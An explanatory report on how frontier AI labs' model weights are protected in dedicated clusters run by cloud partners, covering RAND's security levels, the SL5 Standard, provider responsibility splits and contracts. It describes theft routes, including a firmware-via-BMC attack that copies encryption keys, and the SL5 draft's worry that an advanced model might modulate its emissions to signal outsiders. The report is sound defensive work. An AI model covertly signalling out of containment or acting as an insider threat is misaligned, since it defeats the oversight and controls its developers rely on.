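# Security of dedicated computing clusters built by cloud partners for frontier AI labs

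## What is a dedicated cluster, and what risks remain when nobody else shares it?

A dedicated cluster is a group of linked servers that a cloud company reserves for a single customer. The biggest serve frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and the lab often owns neither the building nor the machines. Microsoft has built supercomputers for OpenAI. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI wrote that Microsoft was the only outside company to receive its unreleased models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built the Project Rainier cluster for Anthropic across several data centers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Oracle and other companies run the Stargate sites for OpenAI.

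The contracts and security designs behind these clusters are mostly secret. Lambda and CoreWeave, two smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips, are better documented, and their practices give a fair idea of how such a cluster works from day to day. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle may do the same, but that is an inference.

### What there is to steal

An AI model consists of model weights, the numbers it has learned. Training is the long computation that sets these numbers, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both need accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. Amazon says the Rainier cluster itself has nearly half a million of them. Each accelerator keeps the weights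 it is working on in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), very fast memory in the same package as the chip.

Whoever copies a model's weights can run the model. According to RAND (2024), an American research organization, a rival trying to rebuild the weights would need the data, the know-how and the money to repeat the training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival with a stolen copy would need only the model's architecture, which it might work out from the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand word fragments.

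Training software also copies the model automatically. It regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can restart after a failure. For a common training method, *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports two bytes per parameter for the weights as the accelerators use them, and another twelve for a more precise master copy and the running averages that guide training. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has 2 terabytes of weights and a full checkpoint of 14 terabytes. Labs need these checkpoints to recover from interruptions. Meta had 419 unexpected ones in 54 days of training Llama 3, nearly eight a day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model.

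### The layers of a server

The host is the server that holds the accelerators. It has ordinary processors, its own memory and an operating system. Many cloud companies also install a hypervisor, software that splits a host into virtual machines and controls each customer's access to the hardware. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, and the customer gets the whole machine.

Dedicated servers can still contain the operator's software. In *CoreWeave*, a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that CoreWeave rents out bare-metal servers but fits each one with a separate processor that handles network isolation and encryption. CoreWeave's staff program this processor.

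Firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs individual components, sits below the operating system and survives reinstalling that system or even replacing the disk. The most sensitive firmware runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on the motherboard with its own network connection, which administrators use to monitor, restart and troubleshoot a server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a BMC can change startup settings and apply firmware updates independently of the operating system. Because every server has a BMC, an intruder on the management network can spread across the whole cluster, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to treat that network as their most sensitive.

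Encryption keeps data from people who lack the key, the secret value that makes it readable again. Operators have long encrypted data at rest on drives and in transit between machines. Data in use is harder to protect because a chip has to compute on readable numbers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that a trusted execution environment is meant to protect data in use by having the hardware wall off an area that the rest of the system, including the machine's administrator, should be unable to read. It is paired with remote attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed proof of which device it is and what software it started with. A lab can demand that proof before it sends a machine any key.

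Cloud companies divide security work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS secures everything from the building up to the host operating system and virtualization layer, while the customer secures the guest operating system and its own applications and chooses its encryption. The customer relies entirely on AWS for physical security. A lab that orders a whole cluster may have negotiated a different division.

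### What exclusivity removes

On a multi-tenant system, other customers' programs run beside the lab's. One of them might break out of its virtual machine and reach the host, infer secrets from side channels such as timing, or read what the previous customer left in an accelerator's memory if the operator failed to clear it. Guo and Tomlinson list all of these risks. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) adds that another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed fabric may be able to access its neighbor's memory.

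A single-tenant cluster has no such neighbors, which prevents attacks that would start from them. The protection depends on how much of the infrastructure is reserved for the lab. Jain and colleagues also describe attacks from a machine that has no part in the lab's work but shares a management network with the lab's machines, a route that would remain open if only the servers were exclusive. According to the security description of its Private Cloud, Lambda dedicates the switches, routers, firewalls and storage drives to the customer as well as the servers, and will build a locked cage around them if the customer asks early enough.

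A lab with exclusive use of a server may not be the first customer to have used it. At CoreWeave, repaired machines wait in a queue until a cluster needs them, and a server may move from one customer to another. Before it does, CoreWeave restarts it from a clean system image and uses attestation to check the firmware, according to Nanos and colleagues. The firmware check matters because an implant at that level would survive the restart.

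### Who is still there

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models on cloud infrastructure, lists hostile customers on the same hardware and untrusted operators as separate threats. A dedicated cluster addresses only the first. An administrator with root privileges, meaning full control of a machine, can still read its memory and take the model weights from it.

The number of such administrators depends on the service the lab buys. Lambda promises that under its "physical only" option it keeps no logical access after the handover, so its staff can touch the machines but cannot log in unless the customer lets them. Under its managed option, it says, staff keep their logins, which the customer can audit and revoke. An outside operator needs at least physical access, because somebody must still replace broken parts. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama run, that means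 visits every day. Nanos and colleagues specifically note that all of CoreWeave's technicians are its own employees, which suggests that buyers cannot assume this of other providers.

People other than the operator's staff can also get access. Lambda admits data center companies with a specific need, and local authorities where building codes require it. An outside contractor destroys its worn-out drives. Several companies can be involved in one cluster, as in a deal reported on August 31, 2026. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* cited an unnamed source who said Anthropic would rent capacity from Lambda at a Texas site that Hut 8, a former crypto-mining company, is developing. The Wall Street Journal added that Nvidia would hold the lease. If both reports are right, Hut 8 is the landlord, Nvidia is its tenant and the maker of the chips,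 Lambda is the operator, and Anthropic owns the weights. The terms of that deal are not public and may differ from Lambda's standard ones. A landlord has no obvious reason to log in to a server, but it may control doors, power and cooling, and an attack on power or cooling can stop a cluster without anyone touching its data.

A dedicated cluster can still contain back doors that an attacker planted in its servers, accelerators or network switches at the factory. Labs have little leverage over hardware suppliers, because only a few companies make the parts.

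The remaining group is the lab's own people. Nanos and colleagues argue that even customers who rent an entire data center need to keep groups of users apart on the same hardware, because they "still hire and fire interns, consultants, partner companies, academic collaborators". Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, because agents act on their own inside the system. In one respect the lab's staff are more dangerous than the operator's, since an engineer's stolen account may give access to far more than a technician's badge. On Lambda's standard design, the customer receives root access to every compute server, and every compute server can reach every other over the fast internal network.

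### A checkpoint's journey

Suppose that the trillion-parameter model is training on a cluster of Lambda's published design, and the software is about to save a checkpoint.

The weights start out in readable form in the accelerators' memory (HBM), even with Nvidia's confidential computing, its version of a trusted execution environment, switched on. Jain and colleagues explain that the hardware controls who may read this memory but does not encrypt its contents, because the chip needs the weights constantly and decrypting them would take too long. The lab's engineers with root access could therefore copy them. Someone with physical access and equipment to probe the chip could, in principle, do the same. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of defenses against the most capable states, notes that commercial chip makers leave this attack out of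 their threat models. A thief would get only a fragment of the weights from one accelerator, since large models are split over many.

Next the software copies each fragment into the host's memory, where fragments usually go first, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). The copy travels over PCIe, the link between accelerator and host. Without confidential computing, which encrypts that link, the data is exposed. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network without loss by passively recording unencrypted PCIe traffic. The attack requires a device inside the server, which a repair technician could install more easily than a hacker. Once the fragment is in host memory, anyone with root privileges can read it, as can the hypervisor's administrators on a virtualized server, unless the host's processor has its own trusted execution environment.

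Some systems then put a second copy in the memory of a neighboring machine, so that one crash does not destroy the snapshot. Han and colleagues do this in a prototype they tested on 16 GPUs. They designed it for fast recovery, and the design as they describe it does not use encryption. The second copy means that an intruder or a technician might find the same fragment on one more server. The labs' own practices are not public.

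The fragments come together in the cluster's persistent storage, which holds all 14 terabytes in one system and is therefore the most convenient place to steal the model. Lambda encrypts the drives, so neither a thief who removes one nor the contractor who shreds it can read the data. This does not stop someone who logs in with permission to read the files, because the storage system decrypts them on request. Data read from storage also crosses the cluster's internal cables unencrypted. Lambda leaves it unencrypted for speed and argues that the locked building protects it. Lambda creates a separate key for each cluster but does not state who keeps it. A lab that distrusts these arrangements can encrypt each file before writing it and keep the key. The storage administrators then hold only encrypted data, and readable copies exist only on the machines that compute on them.

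When training ends, the lab sends the model to a site that will serve users. It can leave out the data that only training needs, which shrinks the file from 14 terabytes to 2. In Lambda's design, the file leaves through a firewall that the customer controls, over either a private line or an encrypted tunnel across the internet. The tunnel runs between the firewalls at the two sites. It protects the file from anyone who taps the line between them, but not from someone who steals the tunnel's credentials or takes over a firewall. If the lab has also encrypted the file itself, these attackers still can't read it.

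At the inference site, the host decrypts the weights and loads them into accelerator memory, where they stay unchanged while the service runs. Jain and colleagues consider the weights more exposed at this stage than during training, when they keep changing and remain in a few tightly managed clusters. After training, identical copies sit on many machines in other companies' data centers. Jain and colleagues write that most inference runs without confidential computing because it slows the work by 10 to 20 percent. They cite no count of deployments and are proposing their own defense for this gap, so the claim is plausible but not established.

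The same kinds of people could reach the weights at the new site, but they work for whichever companies own and run it. If the site also serves other customers, a finished copy of the model sits alongside their systems, even though the lab paid to keep other customers out of its training cluster.

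## What would it take to keep model weights from a state attacker?

A state intelligence service can bribe a technician, steal an engineer's account and tamper with a shipment of servers in one operation, and it can keep trying for years. Planning against such an attacker usually starts with *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security specialists in government.

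### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get closer to the weights or copy them. They include guessing passwords, exploiting unpatched software, wiretapping, tampering with equipment, bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

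RAND then sorted attackers into five operational capacities, from amateurs (OC1) to the best-resourced states (OC5). Its experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation at each capacity would be to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company with only basic defenses. The five security levels match the five capacities, so SL3 is the protection a lab needs against OC3. RAND generally put a defense in the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters. Eight vectors scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 but higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals can do without defenses against those vectors.

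| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year |
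| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the lab is for the attacking state. A lab at SL4 should withstand an attack when it is one of a hundred targets, but perhaps not when it is the state's most important one.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed more about states, especially over side-channel attacks and whether a state can draw on a large stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the people who would have to fix them). RAND warns that the scores may understate the danger. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so one more break-in costs them far less than the tools did.

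### What SL3 and SL4 require

For physical security at SL1, RAND lists only "data centers of cloud providers", so a lab that rents from a cloud company already meets this requirement. At SL2, the data center must have guards and admit only authorized people. The lab must also review its suppliers' security, encrypt the weights in transit and track all copies. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. The omission matters more when another company runs the cluster, because the insiders then include people the lab did not hire.

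SL3 adds protection against insiders. The lab must keep its weights in central, restricted storage on dedicated devices and reduce the number of people with access. The remaining users work through software that lets them run the model but makes the weights hard to copy. RAND considers this workable because most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and both staff and automated systems monitor them. Guards sweep the site for intruders and hidden devices. The lab also pays an elite outside team to attack it and gives that team its designs and code. RAND assumes that attackers at this level will have access or skills nobody expected, so it also requires two independent layers of security in case one fails.

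At SL3, suppliers have to be as secure as the lab, and RAND extends this requirement to "software, hardware, or the air conditioners". Taken literally, it covers the operator of a rented cluster and the landlord's cooling equipment.

SL4 moves much of the enforcement from software into hardware, which an intruder can't easily rewrite remotely. The weights sit in isolated storage, and a hardware limit on its output rate slows anyone copying them. All external interfaces run on specialized hardware. The lab has to log every visit to the storage and ban other devices near it. It also has to protect the storage from eavesdropping and from the simplest TEMPEST attacks, in which a spy reconstructs data from signals that electronic equipment unintentionally emits. RAND includes confidential computing at this level, but only "when available".

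RAND judged that labs could reach SL2 mostly by applying established practice without leaving gaps. It was less optimistic about protecting more capable models, which it said would require immediate investment far beyond what the labs were on course to make. Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies had all invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same security-level scale to a lab's research knowledge and warns that some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

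The outlook for SL5 is worse. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, the best current practices at frontier labs do not reach it. The institute, an American nonprofit, expects that on the present course AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5. It has a stake in the issue because it hosts the project that is trying to get labs to SL5 sooner.

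### The SL5 Standard and its attacker

RAND said its lists were guidance, not a complete standard. The institute's SL5 Task Force is trying to write a complete standard for the top level. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026, after months of work with people from labs, chip companies, data center operators and government. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but note that the acknowledgment does not imply endorsement.

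The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and chips take longer than that, so the first version covers only the measures that labs must begin years ahead. It is a set of additions to SP 800-53, a general catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

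Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. This attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades. Besides its weights, the lab has to protect its research, which could help a rival build a similar model; its training data, where an attacker could plant a back door; and the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation. RAND's levels deal only with theft of the weights.

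The network that Thiergart and colleagues propose is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a lab would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The proposal depends heavily on this assumption because the network has no connection to customers. In 2024, by contrast, RAND assumed that frontier models would usually have to be available online. A newer proposal, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for protecting models after training, with strict partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction.

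### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

All work on the protected models takes place on a network with no outside connection. The network can join several sites, including an office in San Francisco, as long as each site follows the same rules. Two encryption devices from different manufacturers protect every line between sites, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

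An isolated cluster still needs training data from outside. It is held in a physically separate staging area while software, and sometimes people, check it for anything harmful. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet do this screening reliably against a sophisticated attacker. Isolation also has limits, since RAND's 38 attack vectors include digital access to networks with no outside connection.

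Within this network, weight enclaves hold the systems that directly handle the weights for training, inference, fine-tuning or studying a model's internal workings. Every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. These rules would make research difficult, so researchers run most experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. For example, a protected model might design an experiment inside the enclave and send the code out to run on a confined machine that has no access to the weights.

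Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave in a given time, even if nobody notices a theft. This works because the weights are very large, while the answers, plans and code that need to leave are small. A lab can reduce the data it sends out by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers. The method fails if legitimate traffic approaches the size of the model, and Thiergart and colleagues say that the lab then needs other controls. The limit also does little to protect small secrets such as a model's architecture, which, as RAND points out, an engineer can memorize.

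Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, so the 2 terabytes of weights from the earlier example would probably go to a second site on a drive, under guard. These rules might make it impossible to train one model across several sites at once. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle whether this is so, but suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media.

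### The building and the racks

The isolated network may run only inside what the draft calls Red Zones. Labs would build these to selected rules from ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must be shielded and impossible to open. Visitors enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an authorized person in. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material lies open in the room, or within fifteen if it is locked away. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

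The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter than the government's rules about conduits. The rules require hardened, alarmed conduits only for cables with unencrypted traffic, while the draft requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone, encrypted or not. The draft is more lenient about who approves the facility, leaving this to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

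Shielding around the Red Zone keeps radio signals in, and special power equipment prevents spies from gathering information through the electricity supply. Machines that process protected models inside an enclave also need shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for such strong shielding. States can extract sensitive information from a machine's emissions, and an advanced AI model might deliberately vary those emissions to communicate with someone outside. They present deliberate signaling by a model as a possibility and give no evidence that it has happened. They also leave open whether a weaker specification would be enough, which could matter a great deal to anyone buying racks for an entire cluster.

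### The people allowed inside

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, must have a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the site logs what they do. Critical operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them at SenL-5. A lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither can act alone.

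Candidates fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the higher levels, investigators also interview them and their references. The company repeats the screening of SenL-5 staff every 13 months, monitors their work closely and restricts what they may do after leaving. But it can use only information that a private employer may lawfully obtain. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state and suggest labs may need the government's help. They also question whether companies can carry out the monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

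In a rented cluster, the escort rule would burden daily repairs most. An operator would need enough SenL-5 technicians to cover every shift in pairs, or enough other SenL-5 staff to escort ordinary technicians.

### Accelerators that can refuse the host

According to Thiergart and colleagues, an administrator with full control of the host should still be unable to read the weights. This requires the accelerator to control access to its own memory. The accelerator receives encrypted data through the host, blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, and only then decrypts the data and computes on it. It encrypts the results before restoring the host's access.

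The accelerators also encrypt the data they exchange and prove their identity by remote attestation before they receive any secrets. They need protection against physical tampering, which may include erasing their data when someone opens them.

An attacker who controls the host could still misuse an accelerator that runs only signed code. Thiergart and colleagues describe a composition attack, in which the host calls approved operations in an unintended order so that together they copy data out. One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to check the order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another is to combine many small operations into larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination.

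Commercial accelerators do not yet meet all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor to isolate their memory, so they cannot block the host on their own. Labs have to request such features while the chip is being designed, years before delivery. The draft calls for testing a sample of the delivered chips to check whether they block the host and reject unsigned firmware. Even then, the chip maker remains a weak point because it signs the firmware. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection.

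### How far the other standards go

Government guidance is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson published their NIST draft, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and invited comments until September 25. As of late August, NIST listed no later version. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has guidance. Its broad recommendations include checking every user and device continuously, monitoring access to models and data, using confidential computing and having a person approve critical actions. SP 800-239 also mentions rate limits on outgoing data for some high-security sites but does not set a figure.

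Guo and Tomlinson's draft gives guidance only on the computing environment. It describes threats from suppliers and insiders, but has no guidance on how to build a wall or vet a technician. A parallel effort is meant to cover the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff. The SL5 Standard departs most from ordinary commercial practice in these areas.

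Guo and Tomlinson's most useful idea for rented clusters is a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators need to protect the data center from malicious code that either of them might run. Their dilemma describes shared infrastructure. On a dedicated training cluster, the lab is both the user and the model owner, but its conflict with the operator remains. The operator has reason to inspect what runs on its machines, since a customer with full control of a bare-metal server could plant malicious code in its startup firmware. Confidential computing helps the lab limit what the operator can see, which it has reason to do, but makes the operator's inspection harder.

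Other standards are being developed. The agenda for a NIST workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026 lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND titled "RAND SL3 Standard" (NIST, 2026). RAND does not appear to have published the standard. It could matter sooner than the SL5 work, because SL3 is much closer to what companies do today. The agenda also lists a NIST talk on a framework for AI data center security standards and an SL5 Task Force talk on adapting ICD 705 to AI data centers.

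Meanwhile, labs have to make do with general standards. The Foundation for American Innovation examined the most widely used ones, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO 27001 and the SOC 2 auditing framework, and concluded that none of them was written with AI training in mind. It found six main gaps:

- Conventional defenses inspect traffic entering and leaving a site, while most traffic in a training cluster stays inside, where there may be no point at which to inspect it.
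- The management network multiplies the damage from a single break-in.
- Accelerators, network cards and switches all bring their own firmware, which buyers have to trust.
- Existing standards do not adequately cover checkpoints.
- Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and operators may hesitate to shut down a cluster because lost computing time is so expensive.
- Commercial standards rarely require protection against emissions.

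The foundation recommends adapting existing standards, as Thiergart and colleagues did, instead of starting again. One of the standards it examined is SP 800-171, NIST's rules for sensitive government information held by contractors, and RAND's SL3 includes compliance with it. Given the foundation's findings, a lab could comply fully with SP 800-171 and still have unguarded checkpoints, unless it also follows RAND's specific rules for weights.

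### Which company has to do it

None of these documents specifies which company must carry out a given control when the lab does not operate its own cluster. RAND addresses its measures to the AI companies. Guo and Tomlinson name the three parties to the dilemma but do not divide the work among them. The Foundation for American Innovation avoids the problem by assuming a data center with one tenant and one owner, and leaves other arrangements to later research.

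The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explain how a company that develops and trains models should implement each control in the alliance's AI framework. A lab can use them to identify its own responsibilities, but they cannot oblige a building's owner to install interlocking doors.

Thiergart and colleagues come closest to an answer. They generally refer to "the organization", and they keep a NIST rule that purchase contracts must identify who is responsible for security. Another rule requires the main contractor to pass its security requirements to its subcontractors, and they want labs to examine those subcontractors' suppliers as well. If a lab hired an operator on these terms, the contractor who shreds the operator's old drives would also have to meet the relevant requirements.

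A landlord may be outside this chain. In the reported Texas deal, Hut 8 would lease to Nvidia, so it might have no contract with Anthropic or Lambda in which either could set the rules for walls, doors and shielding. Anthropic would have to get those terms through Nvidia or sign a separate agreement with Hut 8.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also do not specify whether the chief security officer who approves a Red Zone works for the lab or the operator, or whether both people who authorize an operation on the weights may be the operator's employees. If so, a site could follow the two-person rule with no one from the lab present.

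## Which layers does the lab control, and which does the provider?

How much of a dedicated cluster a lab controls depends mainly on the service it buys. Lambda sells these clusters in three forms. With bare-metal rental, Lambda handles only the physical hardware, and the lab runs the machines itself. In a co-managed cluster, Lambda's staff keep their logins and share the work of running the machines. In a fully managed cluster, Lambda runs the machines, and the lab submits its work through Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to machines.

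Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) lists who is responsible for each control under each arrangement. CoreWeave, Nvidia and Nscale, another AI cloud company, also publish divisions of responsibility, but for more general cloud services. The table below follows Lambda's document where it gives an answer and otherwise draws on the other companies' documents and contracts. Italics mark inferences, and "not stated" means that none of the four companies publishes a clear answer. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle may divide the work differently for the labs they serve.

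| Layer | Bare-metal rental | Co-managed | Fully managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Operator or landlord | Same | Same |
| Power and cooling controls | Operator or landlord for the building; not stated for the power strips in the racks | Same | Operator or landlord for the building; *operator* for the power strips |
| Guards and entry | Operator or landlord; the lab can control the door of its own cage | Same | Same |
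| Hardware repair and disposal | Operator, when the lab files a ticket | Operator, in agreed maintenance windows | Operator |
| Firmware and management controllers | Operator at delivery; not stated afterwards | Operator at delivery; not stated afterwards | *Operator* |
| Host software | Lab | Lab and operator | Operator |
| Network | Lab controls the outer firewall; not stated for the management network | Operator proposes changes to the outer firewall, lab approves them | Rules set through Kubernetes; not stated who approves them |
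| Storage and keys | Lab controls access to the data; not stated who holds the drives' key | Same, with help from the operator if the lab approves | Same on paper, but *the operator can reach data on the machines it runs* |
| Job scheduling | *Lab* | *Lab, perhaps with the operator's help* | Operator runs the scheduler, lab submits jobs |
| User identity | Lab | Lab | Lab for its own users; operator for the machines' administrators |
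| Logging and incident response | Lab monitors its own software; *each company investigates its own systems* | Shared; the lab can see a log of the operator's actions | Operator supplies the logs; response is shared or not stated |

### Where the providers disagree

Most of the disagreements arise because the companies sell different services. Nvidia's *Shared Responsibility Model* is for cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips to several tenants. It makes the operator responsible for everything from the host operating system and job scheduling down to the building, and the tenant responsible for its own applications. Lambda's fully managed service has a similar division, but under Lambda's bare-metal terms, the lab patches the operating system, creates the accounts and sets up the logging.

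CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* makes the client responsible for its applications, its data and the guest operating system on any virtual server, and CoreWeave responsible for storage, computing and the network. A bare-metal server has no guest operating system, only one that runs directly on the machine, and the page doesn't make clear who must secure that operating system.

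The companies also differ over who controls the network. Lambda gives bare-metal customers full control of the firewall through which data leaves the cluster. Nscale's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Nscale responsible for network security in its AI services. The SL5 Standard relies on an egress limit, which caps outgoing data. If the operator controls the equipment that enforces this limit, the operator's staff may also be able to raise it.

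The providers agree more about user identity, which Lambda, CoreWeave and Nscale all leave mainly to the customer. But on a fully managed cluster, managing user accounts can give the lab little control over the machines. The lab decides which of its employees may submit a job, while Lambda keeps exclusive administrative access to the machines that run it. At least under the published terms, the lab has no say over which Lambda employees have that access.

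Lambda's documents are not entirely consistent. In the overview, Lambda promises that customers can revoke its access immediately and at any time, which is hard to reconcile with exclusive access under the fully managed service. It also promises customers root access to every server in the cluster, including the management servers. In its online security description, Lambda promises root access only to the compute servers and the head nodes that coordinate them, and describes the management servers as its own tools for monitoring the cluster. A lab that wants Lambda to have no logins at all would need to know what happens to the management servers after the handover.

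### What the published divisions leave vague

Nscale's published matrix covers running models, fine-tuning them and storing datasets. Nscale tells customers to email its help desk about computing, networking and storage products, which are the layers that matter most to a lab renting a training cluster.

None of the four companies has a separate entry for firmware. Lambda delivers its servers with the latest firmware it has validated and with secure passwords on their remote-management processors (BMCs). It does not state who keeps those passwords after the handover or who installs later updates to the server firmware. Under its terms for network equipment, Lambda helps with updates when asked and takes no action without the customer's approval.

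The BMCs share a management network with the switches' control ports and smart power strips, so whoever controls the management network can typically also cut power to servers and reconfigure the network between them. A dedicated firewall separates the management network from the lab's ordinary traffic, and another protects an emergency internet connection for use when the main network fails. Lambda does not specify who controls these firewalls, but its promise to keep no logical access under the physical-only option should cover them if meant literally.

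Responsibility for incident response is similarly vague. Nscale marks it as shared without explaining who does what. Lambda makes the customer responsible for monitoring and alerts on its own workloads, but its matrix has no entry for what happens after an alert.

### How firmware can defeat the lab's encryption

Suppose a lab rents bare-metal servers, controls their operating system and encrypts every checkpoint with its own key before saving it, but the operator still has the BMC passwords. The analysis below is inferred from how servers start up, not from a real incident.

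A dishonest employee of the operator, or a hacker with a stolen password, could log in to a server's BMC over the management network, install altered startup firmware and restart the server. The restart may not attract attention in a large cluster where hardware fails every day.

The startup firmware runs before the operating system and loads it into memory. The altered version can change the operating system as it loads, adding hidden code that reads the server's memory. The lab's software then starts as usual, fetches the encryption key and encrypts the next checkpoint. The software needs the key in memory to do this, so the hidden code can copy it. Reinstalling the operating system would not help, because the altered firmware would still be there and could add the hidden code again.

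The hidden code could also copy the weights before the lab encrypts them, but the attacker would then have to move up to 14 terabytes past the lab's firewall. The key is far easier to get out, because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long and an egress limit designed to stop terabytes would not block it. The attacker would still need the encrypted files, but these are on drives that the operator's technicians maintain. The drives' own encryption would be another obstacle, unless the operator kept that key too.

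The lab could reduce the damage by giving each server a different key. It could also require remote attestation of the firmware before sending a key. Attestation works only if the operator cannot forge it, so it has to depend on a secret inside the chip that the operator cannot extract. Without attestation, the lab's control of the host software depends on the honesty of whoever controls the firmware.

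### What CoreWeave promised OpenAI

A lab can also rely on a contract, and one large example is partly public. CoreWeave (2025) described OpenAI's capacity as "dedicated" when it announced their first deal that March. In September, CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of the companies' contracts at up to about $22.4 billion. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers.

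The agreement divides the cluster into two parts. "CoreWeave Systems" are the equipment and infrastructure CoreWeave uses to provide the service. The "Customer Environment" is whatever OpenAI deploys or manages on top of it. OpenAI alone is responsible for securing its environment, unless an incident results from CoreWeave or a subcontractor breaching the agreed security standards. Each company takes the lead in investigating incidents in its own part. CoreWeave also does the hands-on repairs.

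The main text mentions firmware only as a possible cause of hardware failure. Firmware is probably part of the CoreWeave Systems, since these include all the hardware. OpenAI may scan those systems and try to break into them, but it must give CoreWeave the results and keep them confidential. It may not decompile or reverse-engineer the systems, subject to exceptions that are partly redacted. If firmware is part of the CoreWeave Systems, OpenAI could test a BMC by attacking it from outside but might need permission to reverse-engineer its code.

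CoreWeave also promises not to access data in OpenAI's environment except where the law requires it, and then only after written notice. The definition of this data includes any files that OpenAI creates or stores there, so it should cover checkpoints and weights. These terms are much stricter than those in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, which lets CoreWeave access Meta's data as necessary to provide the service. This may be because Meta's agreement also covers managed software, which is hard to run without some access. Both restrictions are legal promises, which do not in themselves prevent CoreWeave's staff from looking at the data.

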